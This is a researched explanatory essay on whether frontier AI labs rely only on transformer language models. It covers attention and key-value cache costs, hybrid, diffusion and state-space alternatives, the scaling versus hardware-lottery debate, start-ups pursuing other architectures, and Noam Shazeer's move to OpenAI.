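# Are Frontier AI Labs Building Only Transformer Language Models? What Disclosures and Open-Weight Models Show

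## What a transformer language model is, and what would count as an alternative

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates what comes next. A transformer language model does this with the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. As far as outsiders can tell, the best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use models of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how they build their current systems, so outsiders have to guess whether these companies are also pursuing other designs and whether their products already use some of them. Judging this requires defining the standard design and deciding how far a system must depart from it to count as an alternative.

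### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a model whose parameters anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Given the text so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand runs. Researchers call this autoregressive generation.

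Training uses the same task. The network receives existing text and assigns a probability to the token that actually came next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and lower is better. For a single token, a probability of one quarter gives 1.39 and a probability of one half gives 0.69.

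### Attention

To predict well, the network has to bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Recurrent networks, the older solution, go through a text from left to right and keep updating a running summary. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, threw the running summary out and connected every position to the others directly. Each layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how relevant the second is to the first, and the values carry the content that gets passed along. In full:

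$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d_k* is the length of a key vector. The softmax function turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Dividing by the square root of *d_k* keeps long vectors from producing very large scores, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would stall training.

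As an example with invented numbers, suppose the tokens are "the cat sat", the keys have length 4, and the query for "sat" has dot products of 0, 4 and 2 with the keys for "the", "cat" and "sat". Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The output at "sat" is therefore 9% the value of "the", 67% the value of "cat" and 24% the value of "sat". The vector at that position now carries much information about who sat, which helps the model predict what comes next.

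For "cat", the sum includes only "the" and "cat", because a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity. For "the", it includes only "the" itself. Because the mask blocks access to later tokens, the model can process a training text in a single pass and predict the next token at every position without seeing it first.

A real model runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. After the attention step, a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Llama-3-70B, an open model Meta released in 2024, has 80 such layers, each with 64 query heads.

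### Why long texts are expensive

The three-token example needed six scores: one for "the", two for "cat", three for "sat". A text of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n*+1)/2, so ten times the text means roughly a hundred times the scores. "Attention Is All You Need" puts the work of an attention layer at *n*²·*d*, where *d* is the width of the vectors, and that of a recurrent layer at *n*·*d*². Attention therefore takes less computation when the number of tokens is smaller than the vector width. In 2017, when the task was translating single sentences with vectors 512 wide, it took much less. Attention also doesn't have to process the tokens one after another, which suits chips that do thousands of multiplications in parallel. Llama-3-70B has vectors 8,192 wide, but a million-token text is about 120 times longer than that, so at that length attention takes more computation than recurrence.

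Memory is the other cost. Because of the mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change as the text grows, so serving software stores them instead of computing them afresh for each new token. Engineers call this store the key–value cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size as

$$B = 2 \cdot L \cdot n_{kv} \cdot d_h \cdot s \cdot w$$

for *L* layers, *n_kv* key–value heads per layer, heads of dimension *d_h*, a text of *s* tokens and *w* bytes per number; the 2 is there because both keys and values need storing. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key–value heads, dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number, which comes to 327,680 bytes, a third of a megabyte for a single word fragment. At 128,000 tokens the cache takes 42 GB. At a million it takes 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB of the model's own parameters and more than four of Nvidia's H100 chips can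 hold.

Serving many users at once makes reading the parameters more efficient, because everyone in a batch shares one copy. It doesn't do the same for the cache, because each conversation needs its own and each new token requires reading all of it. Singh calculates that attention in a model like this one does at most 8 arithmetic operations per byte read, while an H100 could do about 295, so nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Models that reason at length before answering have made this worse by lengthening a single request from thousands of tokens toward hundreds of thousands.

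Designers can shrink the cache by storing less per token. Llama-3-70B already uses grouped-query attention, in which eight query heads share each key-value head, cutting the cache to an eighth. The Chinese company DeepSeek compresses keys and values into a smaller vector, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a cache of 70 KB per token, against 516 KB for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The cache still grows with every token. To prevent this, a layer must stop storing tokens separately. Linear attention does so by merging each new token into a memory of fixed size. By the formulas in Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, this memory holds *d_h* × *d_h* numbers per head, while an ordinary cache adds 2·*d_h* per token. With heads of dimension 128, the fixed memory takes up as much room as 64 tokens of cache, however long the text. The drawback is that the layer can no longer look up individual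 past tokens or recover information lost in compression.

### How a model gets made

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and code. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or work through a problem at length. Its loss on unseen text (the pretraining loss) is therefore a fairly clean measure of how well the network, data and training method work together.

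In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the higher-graded ones more likely. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models this way for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, then trained one model to imitate them all. The reward does not depend on predicting a corpus, but the finished model still writes one token at a time.

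Many large models are also mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many smaller feed-forward networks instead of a single one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but doesn't change attention, and therefore doesn't change the cache.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published. Anyone can inspect its architecture, because the parameters can't be run without it. The training data usually stay private. OpenAI documents *gpt oss* down to the dimension of its attention heads, but describes the pretraining data as "trillions" of tokens of text.

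### One phrase, two questions

The term "transformer language model" combines a claim about the network, that it relies on attention, with a claim about the training goal, that it is next-token prediction. A model can easily have one of these features without the other, but people tend to treat them as a package because most leading models have both.

A diffusion language model is trained on text in which random tokens have been replaced by a blank marker, and it learns to fill in the blanks. To write, it starts from a row of blanks and fills in many positions at each of several steps. Raschka points out that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, does this with the architecture of Llama 3. The main change is the removal of the mask that hides later tokens, so each position can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. This method could be faster, since 64 steps might produce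 an answer that would otherwise take 2,000, but tokens chosen in parallel may not fit together. Raschka relays an example in which a model has to name one of New York, New Orleans, Mexico City and Panama City, and picks "New" and "City", which together name none of them.

Mamba's language versions predict the next token, as Llama does, but use a different architecture. Mamba is a state-space model, a modern recurrent network that carries a fixed-size state forward instead of looking back at every token. *DiffuMamba* (Singh, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2025) changed both the architecture and the prediction task by training a Mamba network to fill in blanks.

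| | Goal: predict the next token | Goal: something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformer** | Llama-3-70B | LLaDA (fills in blanks) |
| **Not a transformer** | Mamba | DiffuMamba (fills in blanks) |

At 1.3 billion parameters, DiffuMamba matched a transformer trained with the same diffusion objective. Its average perplexity over seven text collections was 55.1, against 55.4 for the transformer (lower is better), and it generated long sequences up to 8.2 times as fast. A version with attention in one of every five layers did better than both, at 51.2. These results show that combining diffusion with Mamba can work at small scale, but they are little evidence of whether it would work at the frontier, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than a thousand times as many parameters.

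The table's categories are not exact. DeepSeek-V4 has extra modules that learn to predict more than one token ahead, but it still fits a slightly loose definition of next-token prediction. Models that mix attention with recurrent layers fall between the two rows, and even specialists rely on judgment to classify them. Raschka regards some as transformers with state-space parts and others as state-space models with transformer parts, but concedes that they could all go in a single category.

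### Four degrees of departure

Surveys tend to sort new designs by mechanism. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), for example, treats linear attention, sparse attention, hybrids and diffusion separately. To judge whether a lab has moved away from transformers, it is more useful to sort designs into four groups by how far they depart from the standard transformer.

The mildest kind of change replaces a component of the model, which remains a stack of attention and feed-forward layers and still learns by predicting tokens. Grouped-query attention and mixtures of experts are changes of this kind. DeepSeek-V4 also fits here. It alternates two kinds of compressed attention. One merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens, and each query then attends to only a selection of the merged entries. The other merges far more tokens into each entry, and each query attends to all the entries. At a context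 of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 10% of its predecessor's cache and 27% of the arithmetic per token. DeepSeek still describes the model as a transformer.

A hybrid model goes further and replaces some attention layers with linear-attention or state-space layers. A common ratio is three of these layers to one attention layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one such model. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model from July 2026, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) also apply "hybrid" to models that mix two forms of attention, such as layers that cover the whole text and layers that cover only the most recent part of it. DeepSeek-V4 is a hybrid by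 their definition but not by the narrower one used here, because none of its layers replaces the stored tokens with a recurrent state.

Some theory suggests that hybrids differ from transformers in what they can compute, as well as in how much computation they need. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the network must apply a chain of functions, each to the result of the last, within a single pass. Three layers of full attention can handle a chain of two functions, but one layer of full attention followed by 4,096 linear layers cannot. The proof has little direct bearing on real systems, because in the two-function case it applies only when the text is at least as long as the layer's size in bits (heads times dimension times precision) raised to the power of 1,024, and no text will ever be that long. Ye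 and colleagues describe the task as theoretical and leave the practical implications to be checked. The result is a reason to expect linear layers to be poor substitutes for full attention in some kinds of multi-step lookup, but how much this handicaps a working model has to be measured.

A wholly different network has no attention layers, and a pure Mamba model is the clearest example. Everything such a model retains about a document has to fit in its fixed-size state, whether the document is one page long or a thousand.

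A lab can make the remaining departure, a different training goal or kind of data, independently of the other three, because it doesn't require changing the network. Diffusion language models are one example, and Google has shown one called Gemini Diffusion. Another is world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes, often from video or sensor readings. The boundary with transformer language models is unclear here too. Code World Model, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, learned from records of running programs to predict what each line does to the variables. But its network is an ordinary transformer that outputs its predictions as tokens, and Raschka would sooner call it a language model with a world model added.

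Whether the frontier labs are building only transformer language models depends on what counts as an alternative. If a changed component counts, the answer has been no for years; even *gpt oss* modifies the attention mechanism of the 2017 transformer. A hybrid is harder to detect in a closed model, because it also produces text token by token, leaving users with little evidence except price and speed. A switch to diffusion would probably be easier to notice, since the text would no longer appear strictly from left to right. Statements from inside the companies also need careful reading. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. We can learn a good deal about the training goal from this, but not which network is used, since a Mamba model is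 a predictor too.

People outside the labs have practical reasons to care whether frontier models are transformers. Forecasters extend past trends, and a trend may break when the method changes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found OpenAI's loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before, which raises the question of what changed. Oversight often relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and there is some theoretical support for doing so with transformers. Ye and colleagues recount that a transformer of fixed size can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm if it writes out intermediate steps, and probably can't if it doesn't. A design that reasoned in internal numbers (latent reasoning) would leave much less to read. Researchers who can inspect the internals only of open-weight models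 also have to hope that closed models work similarly. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much open models gain from advances outside pretraining, with proposals for pacing AI development in mind, and is unsure whether the figure holds for closed frontier models.

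## Two explanations of why labs keep building transformers

Most people in this debate agree that the big AI companies put nearly all of their research and capital budgets into pre-trained transformers, as Fast Company's *The AI industry’s massive bet on transformer models may not be enough* reports. One explanation is that transformers keep improving as they get larger, so a lab that switched would waste money. The other is that labs, chipmakers and investors have locked themselves into the first design that worked at scale and are neglecting better ones.

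### The case for staying with transformers

The argument starts from predictability. In 2020 OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls with training computation along a power law. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* puts the rate at about 11% lower loss for ten times the computation, which corresponds roughly to

$$L(C) = L_0 \cdot C^{-0.05}$$

where *C* is computation as a multiple of some starting run and *L*₀ is the loss of that run. The exponent is tiny, so progress is expensive: halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives the training computation of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as 4×10²¹, 3×10²³ and 2×10²⁵ operations, or about 70 times more at each step, and compares this appetite to brute force. By the formula, each step lowers the loss by about 19%. A defender of scaling can grant all of this. A company about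 to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run wants to know roughly what it will get, and nobody can offer that forecast for a design that no one has trained at a large size.

Existing chips and software also favor transformers. A challenger needs its own training methods, low-level chip code and production systems, all of which transformers already have. In an interview reported in 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini, says that a design which is better in theory but runs inefficiently on real hardware has no practical value. Anil has no stake in defending today's architectures, having co-founded a company this year to replace them.

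The last step concerns rivals that beat the transformer in small experiments but lose to it in large ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a transformer's loss is 3.00·*C*^−0.050 and a rival's is 2.85·*C*^−0.045, where *C* = 1 is the computation used in a small experiment. In that experiment the rival's loss is 5% lower, and the transformer would need 2.8 times the computation to match it. The curves cross at about 28,500 times the starting computation. At a million times, the transformer's loss is 1.50 and the rival's is 1.53, and the rival would need about 50% more computation to match the transformer, so a lab that chose the rival based on the small experiment would have the worse design at that scale.

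It is unclear how often the ranking of two real designs reverses as models grow. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that speech transformers improved more steeply with scale than LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. Hestness and colleagues (2017) had found that changing the architecture mostly shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope. If so, a design that does better at small scale would also do better at large scale. Labs had good reasons to dismiss linear attention at first, since early versions reduced accuracy, but those reasons did not last. Raschka had not seen it in a leading open-weight model until 2025, when the Chinese company MiniMax used a variant in a model with 456 billion parameters and others followed.

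Lab leaders make the case more cautiously than their spending suggests. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis says only that "it might be that the existing techniques can just scale up" to human-level AI with some innovation. The article reports that he sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now heads Convergent Research, told the same publication that very large language models "can actually do a whole lot" and may be safer than systems that learn only from their own experience, because they pick up something like ordinary human values from text.

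Lukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, is in a similar position. Effron, in *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, describes him as deeply convinced of how far the current approach has come, with tenfold productivity gains from OpenAI's coding tool, but unsure whether transformers can generalize as people do. In May 2026 the start-up Pathway billed Kaiser for a mock boxing match against three advocates of newer designs, including Llion Jones, another co-author of the 2017 paper. According to Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), the winner was to be decided by measuring applause.

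These people argue that scaling still produces gains and is worth continuing while someone looks for the missing ideas. None of them argues that labs should put everything into transformers, which would be harder to defend. Someone could agree with them and still think that labs don't look hard enough for those ideas.

### The case that labs are locked in

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave this view its best-known phrase in a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the chips and software of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential methods by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly, and the field took off only after people started training networks on graphics chips designed for video games.

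The invented example shows how the same thing could happen now. In the small experiment, the rival needed 2.8 times less arithmetic than the transformer. If existing chips ran its operations a quarter as fast as they run attention, training it would still cost about 40% more. A researcher comparing costs would drop the rival. Chipmakers would then design their next chips for the transformers their customers already run, and the rival would fall further behind for reasons unrelated to how well it learns.

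Hooker and Anil agree that fit with hardware decides which ideas succeed, but they differ on what to make of it. For a company with a product to ship, running well on available chips is part of what makes a design good. Hooker worries that the field as a whole may never find out which ideas it passed over.

Competition adds to the pressure. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, helped show that scale works when he co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network. *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes him as saying that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room", that everyone began doing the same thing, and that the world now has "more companies than ideas". He expects a return to "the age of research again, just with big computers". He is criticizing how labs choose their research, and someone could agree with him and still think the winning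 idea will run on a transformer.

Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", told Fast Company that the industry is "just betting everything on copying GPT" and called this a waste, because the resulting models all do about the same thing. The technical objection is that a transformer can't learn continually because its parameters stay fixed after training, so each new conversation starts from the same place. But Goertzel also says that researchers at DeepMind, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence are exploring networks that might fix this, and credits DeepMind with "incredible diversity". If that's right, the complaint is mainly about how small a share of the industry's effort goes to alternatives. Spending is certainly lopsided, and *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) puts the latest round of commitments to AI computing infrastructure at $500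 billion.

Hooker, who now runs the start-up Adaption Labs, earlier made a claim about luck but now argues that the architecture is reaching its limits. In February 2026 Hooker told Fortune (2026) that most labs would not quadruple their models' size each year, mainly because "we're seeing saturation in the architecture". A Hooker essay, as summarised by Dubach, offers as evidence that small recent models beat much larger old ones. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters beats Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion beats BLOOM with 176 billion. But all four are transformers, so the comparison shows that parameter count is a poor guide to quality, and if anything it suggests that the old architecture had room for improvement. The claim of saturation is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's pretraining loss, which began falling about seven times faster later in 2026, whatever the cause.

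Hooker's essay argues more convincingly that scaling laws predict pretraining loss reliably but performance on actual tasks much less reliably. The "predictable returns" in the first argument are reductions in pretraining loss, and a company can't be sure they will lead to something customers want.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for twelve years, objects mainly to the training goal. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," LeCun said before leaving Meta in November 2025, as Transformer reports. The launch statement of LeCun's company, AMI Labs, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), gives the reasoning. Learning to predict the next piece of data has worked very well for language, but data from cameras and other sensors are continuous, noisy and often unpredictable. A model that has to predict every pixel of a video uses capacity on details such as the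 exact flutter of leaves. LeCun wants the model to predict a summary that omits such details.

Much here depends on whether next-token prediction can produce an internal model of the world anyway, and the evidence is mixed. Transformer recounts a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The network developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later experiment, transformers learned to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York almost without error, but the map implied by their internal activity contained nonsensical routes, so good prediction evidently doesn't guarantee a sound internal model. Neither result is strong evidence about networks thousands of times larger.

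The industry's history counts against a strong version of the lock-in view. DeepMind built its most famous early systems on reinforcement learning, including AlphaZero, which beat specialised programs at several board games without studying human play. When OpenAI showed what large transformers could do, DeepMind and Google Brain rushed to change direction. They switched because a competitor had visibly better results, even though they had a successful programme and a great deal of expertise invested in something else. Switching would cost far more today, but the competition that makes labs copy each other would also make them copy a rival design that worked.

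### What the start-ups have shown

Several researchers who hold the second view have left large labs to act on it, and investors have given some of them large sums.

AMI Labs is the best known. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, when it had twelve employees by the count in heise online's *World model instead of LLM*. It builds world models with LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder *E* turns the present observation *x* and a later observation *y* into short lists of numbers, and a predictor *P* tries to get from one to the other, given an action *a*:

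$$\text{loss} = \lVert P(E(x),a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

JEPA training measures the error between summaries, so the model doesn't have to reproduce pixels. The model could reach zero error by giving every observation the same summary, so training has to prevent this. LeWorldModel, which LeCun wrote with collaborators at Meta and the Canadian institute Mila, does so with one extra term in the loss. It has about 15 million parameters and plans 48 times faster than alternatives that use large pretrained models, according to the French Tech Journal. When an object teleports, the model's prediction error jumps, which suggests it has learned some basic physics from video. But French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* adds that LeWorldModel does best in simple control tasks and trails models with pretrained encoders in visually complex 3D scenes.

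By August 2026, AMI had released only theory papers, with no downloadable parameters or demonstrations. LeCun hopes for industrial uses in 2027. FutureSearch estimates a 21% chance that AMI will beat the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028, and most of that probability comes from areas such as physical reasoning and planning from video. Its forecaster admits to believing in language models. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models complementary to language models. If he is right, AMI could succeed completely without showing that OpenAI or Anthropic had made a mistake. JEPA doesn't necessarily depart from the transformer either, since its encoder can be a transformer, as it is in Meta's V-JEPA 2.

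Pathway does challenge the transformer itself. Its Dragon Hatchling design, published in 2025, imitates the way connections between neurons strengthen as a brain learns. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica that transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience". She also regards written chains of reasoning as something developers have tacked on, and Pathway favours latent reasoning. In August 2026 the company described a successor, BDH-CQ, with 150 million parameters. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, Pathway tested the model on ARC-AGI, a 2019 set of visual puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples, and reported that it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model.

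That is a real result on a test designed to be hard for machines. But it compares a small puzzle-solver with a general model that can write software and discuss medicine, and solving puzzles doesn't require a general model's size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as BDH-CQ. The earlier Dragon Hatchling paper is more relevant to this debate because it tested language. In it, Pathway's researchers reported that the design performed about as well as a GPT-2-like transformer of equal size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. That is a reasonable start, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the comparison stopped at 1 billion parameters, so it doesn't weaken the scaling argument.

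Accelerated Understanding, founded by Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Benedikt Jenik, has dropped both the transformer and language. A physical simulation may need hundreds of points along each dimension of space and time, or hundreds of billions to a trillion points in total. "All of the world's compute will not be enough" to run a transformer on that, Anandkumar says in Latent Space's *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*. The arithmetic supports this claim. Full attention over a trillion points, with each point attending to all the others, requires 10²⁴ scores for one head in one layer, while GPT-3's entire training run took 3×10²³ operations.

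Anandkumar's alternative is the neural operator, a network that learns to turn one function into another, such as today's temperature over the globe into tomorrow's. Lecture slides by Kossaifi set out the Fourier version. Each layer computes, roughly,

$$v_{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(Wv + \mathcal{F}^{-1}(R \cdot \mathcal{F}v)\right)$$

The Fourier transform *F* rewrites the grid of values *v* as a sum of waves, the learned weights *R* strengthen or weaken each wave, and the inverse transform turns the result back into a grid. *W* is an ordinary learned layer and *σ* is a simple nonlinear function. Every wave spans the whole grid, so distant points can influence each other without pairwise comparisons. The computation grows as *n* log *n*, or around 4×10¹³ for a trillion points. The learned weights don't depend on the grid's spacing, so a network trained on 64×64 grids can make predictions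 at 256×256, as Kossaifi shows.

Of the four companies' methods, neural operators have the best record in use. Caltech's page *Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar* describes a neural-operator weather model that is tens of thousands of times faster than physics-based forecasting and now runs at leading weather agencies. According to NDTV's *AI Founders Turned Down Bezos' Billions To Build Physics-First Model*, the company's new model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about 5 million times what Anthropic's and Google's flagship models usually take. That figure measures how much data the model can take in, not how well it predicts at that size. Anandkumar has shown that another design can work better where the data suit it, but none of this bears on chatbots, because language has no smooth grid for the waves to describe.

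Jerry Tworek's company, Core Automation, is aimed most directly at what the big labs do. Tworek spent years at OpenAI as a self-described maximalist about reinforcement learning and expected it to deliver human-level AI by 2025. Models got better at the tasks researchers set them, but Tworek thought the progress did not fully carry over to users' messier problems, and the lab had to collect each new kind of failure and train again. Tworek left in January 2026 and founded the company with Anil.

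According to 机器之心, Tworek and Anil argue that a deployed model can currently learn in only two ways, both poor. It can learn from its context, which is flexible but limited, and it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Or its developer can keep adjusting its parameters, which needs a lot of data and may wipe out older skills. Tworek wants an architecture with a built-in learning procedure that determines what to keep from experience and when to change. Anil also objects that a transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of at most a hundred or so layers, and that writing out reasoning is a slow way to add steps. Neither founder insists on abandoning the transformer altogether.

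At its launch, Core Automation promised architectures that scale better than transformers (The Decoder, *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*). In August it was seeking up to $500 million, according to Axios (2026), and its founders were still explaining what such an architecture would have to do. So far the company is evidence of what two well-placed insiders believe. Their view deserves some weight given what they have seen, but they have no results to compare with a transformer's.

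### Whether a start-up could prove the point

None of these systems has matched a leading language model on general tasks, though most of their developers haven't tried to. World models are further behind than their funding suggests. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". He didn't suggest that they could skip the long scale-up in data and computation that followed GPT-2.

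Defenders of the second view can reply that the alternatives haven't had a fair chance, because only the big labs have enough chips. A rough calculation suggests that this objection applies only to the largest training runs. Suppose an Nvidia H100 rents for $2 an hour and sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations per second in training, about 40% of its peak. Then a run the size of GPT-3's would cost around $400,000, one the size of GPT-4's around $28 million, and one 70 times larger than GPT-4's about $2 billion. AMI's $1.03 billion would cover the GPT-4-sized run more than thirty times, but it could not pay for the largest run. If a new design used the chips only a quarter as well, the GPT-4-sized run would cost about $110 million, which AMI could still afford.

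These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, and the money is recent. Still, they suggest that a shortage of computing power explains why no start-up has beaten the current frontier, but will soon no longer explain why none has published a careful comparison at the scale of GPT-3. Investors are also funding unusual ideas. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company that wants to do without human data. Flapping Airplanes, which might replace even the standard training algorithm, has $180 million, The Decoder reports.

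The best way to distinguish the two explanations would be to train a transformer and a rival design on the same text, in separate runs of 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, tune both with equal care, and publish the loss, the scores on ordinary tasks and the cost in dollars. At the prices above, the largest run would cost about $14 million for a design that suits the chips. Pretraining loss wouldn't measure learning after deployment, so Tworek's idea would need a further test in which both systems do the same job for months and the transformer can keep notes.

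If the rival architecture leads at small scales but falls behind at large ones, the labs were right to stay with transformers. If it keeps its lead per operation at every scale and loses only on cost, Hooker's hardware lottery is the better explanation, and new chips could reverse the outcome. If a rival won on both performance per operation and cost, the first explanation implies that the labs should adopt it within a year or so, as Google once adopted the large transformer, while the second implies that they would find reasons not to.

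## The view that labs have alternatives they have not shown

Both explanations assume that the big labs have little besides transformers. Some observers doubt this and think the labs are already working on successors, or even using them, in secret.

The mildest version of this view is that labs fund research on alternatives. A stronger version is that they have also made undisclosed changes to their main models. The strongest is that at least one lab has a different kind of system that outperforms the models it sells. The evidence is much stronger for some versions than for others. A lab can fund research for years without finding anything it wants to use, and it can change its main model extensively and still be selling a transformer.

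### Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI

Much of the speculation concerns Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need" with seven others. On June 17, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had told its staff that day that Shazeer was joining from Google DeepMind, where he had been co-leading the Gemini models. He had left Google twice before, the second time in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, and Google rehired him in 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal with that company.

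*OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) quotes posts by Shazeer and by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, neither of which mentions architecture. Shazeer praises his old and new colleagues and calls the decision difficult. Altman writes that he has wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and that it "only took 10 years". If Altman's memory is right, he wanted to hire Shazeer before the transformer paper came out in 2017, so his interest did not begin as a plan to replace the transformer.

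According to Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, posted that Shazeer would be the company's new head of architecture research. That title doesn't specify which architectures he will work on. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) describes the job more loosely, as research into methods of building models. The most informative account, 龙's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父*, is second-hand. It relays press reports that Shazeer will both explore new architectures and keep developing the existing transformer at OpenAI.

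A writer for Huxiu, a Chinese business site, plays down the second task. The writer argues that transformers are good at looking back over a text but poor at keeping track of a situation as it changes, and cites a Google DeepMind paper whose examples include a model giving contradictory feedback in a number-guessing game. If larger models won't fix this, the writer reasons, the next generation needs a new design, and one of the people who defined the transformer has gone to OpenAI to look for a successor. This gives OpenAI a motive to replace the transformer but doesn't show that it has found a replacement. The argument also assumes that the returns from larger pretraining runs are shrinking, which fits badly with how fast OpenAI's pretraining loss fell in 2026.

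OpenAI would have wanted Shazeer even if it planned to keep using transformers for another decade. Moyo credits him with a key role in developing mixtures of experts. In 2019 he also proposed that all the query heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, which led to the grouped-query attention used in Llama-3-70B. Both ideas replaced a component of the transformer and made large models cheaper to run. OpenAI could use more such savings. Huxiu, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company spent about $34 billion in 2025 and had a net loss of about $39 billion, part of which came from non-cash accounting items.

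Hiring Shazeer also had value for OpenAI unrelated to network design. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Next Web's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* calls the appointment a signal to the market as well as a research move. Labs were also competing for famous researchers. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic two days after Shazeer's news. Nvidia hired the team behind the start-up Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, the first author of the transformer paper, but this is weak evidence that Nvidia has a successor to the transformer.

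One small clue about what Shazeer did on arrival is a June post by Samuel Smith, who was recruiting pretraining researchers for OpenAI in London. In the post, which the site Backlist copied, Smith mentioned waking up to a meeting invitation from "Noam" and invited people to work on architecture, long context and the science of scaling. Full attention needs the most computation on long texts, so this work could lead to a form of attention that needs less, or to a network without attention.

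### Research on alternatives

Labs almost certainly fund research on new designs, since they advertise jobs doing it. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training*, a job advertisement still online in late November 2026, distinguishes improving "our current architecture" from "long-term bets" on future generations of models. The role is to "design, prototype and scale up new architectures", and it pays $300,000 to $600,000 a year plus shares. The advertisement is better evidence than anything in the posts about Shazeer, because a company has little reason to mislead applicants about the work.

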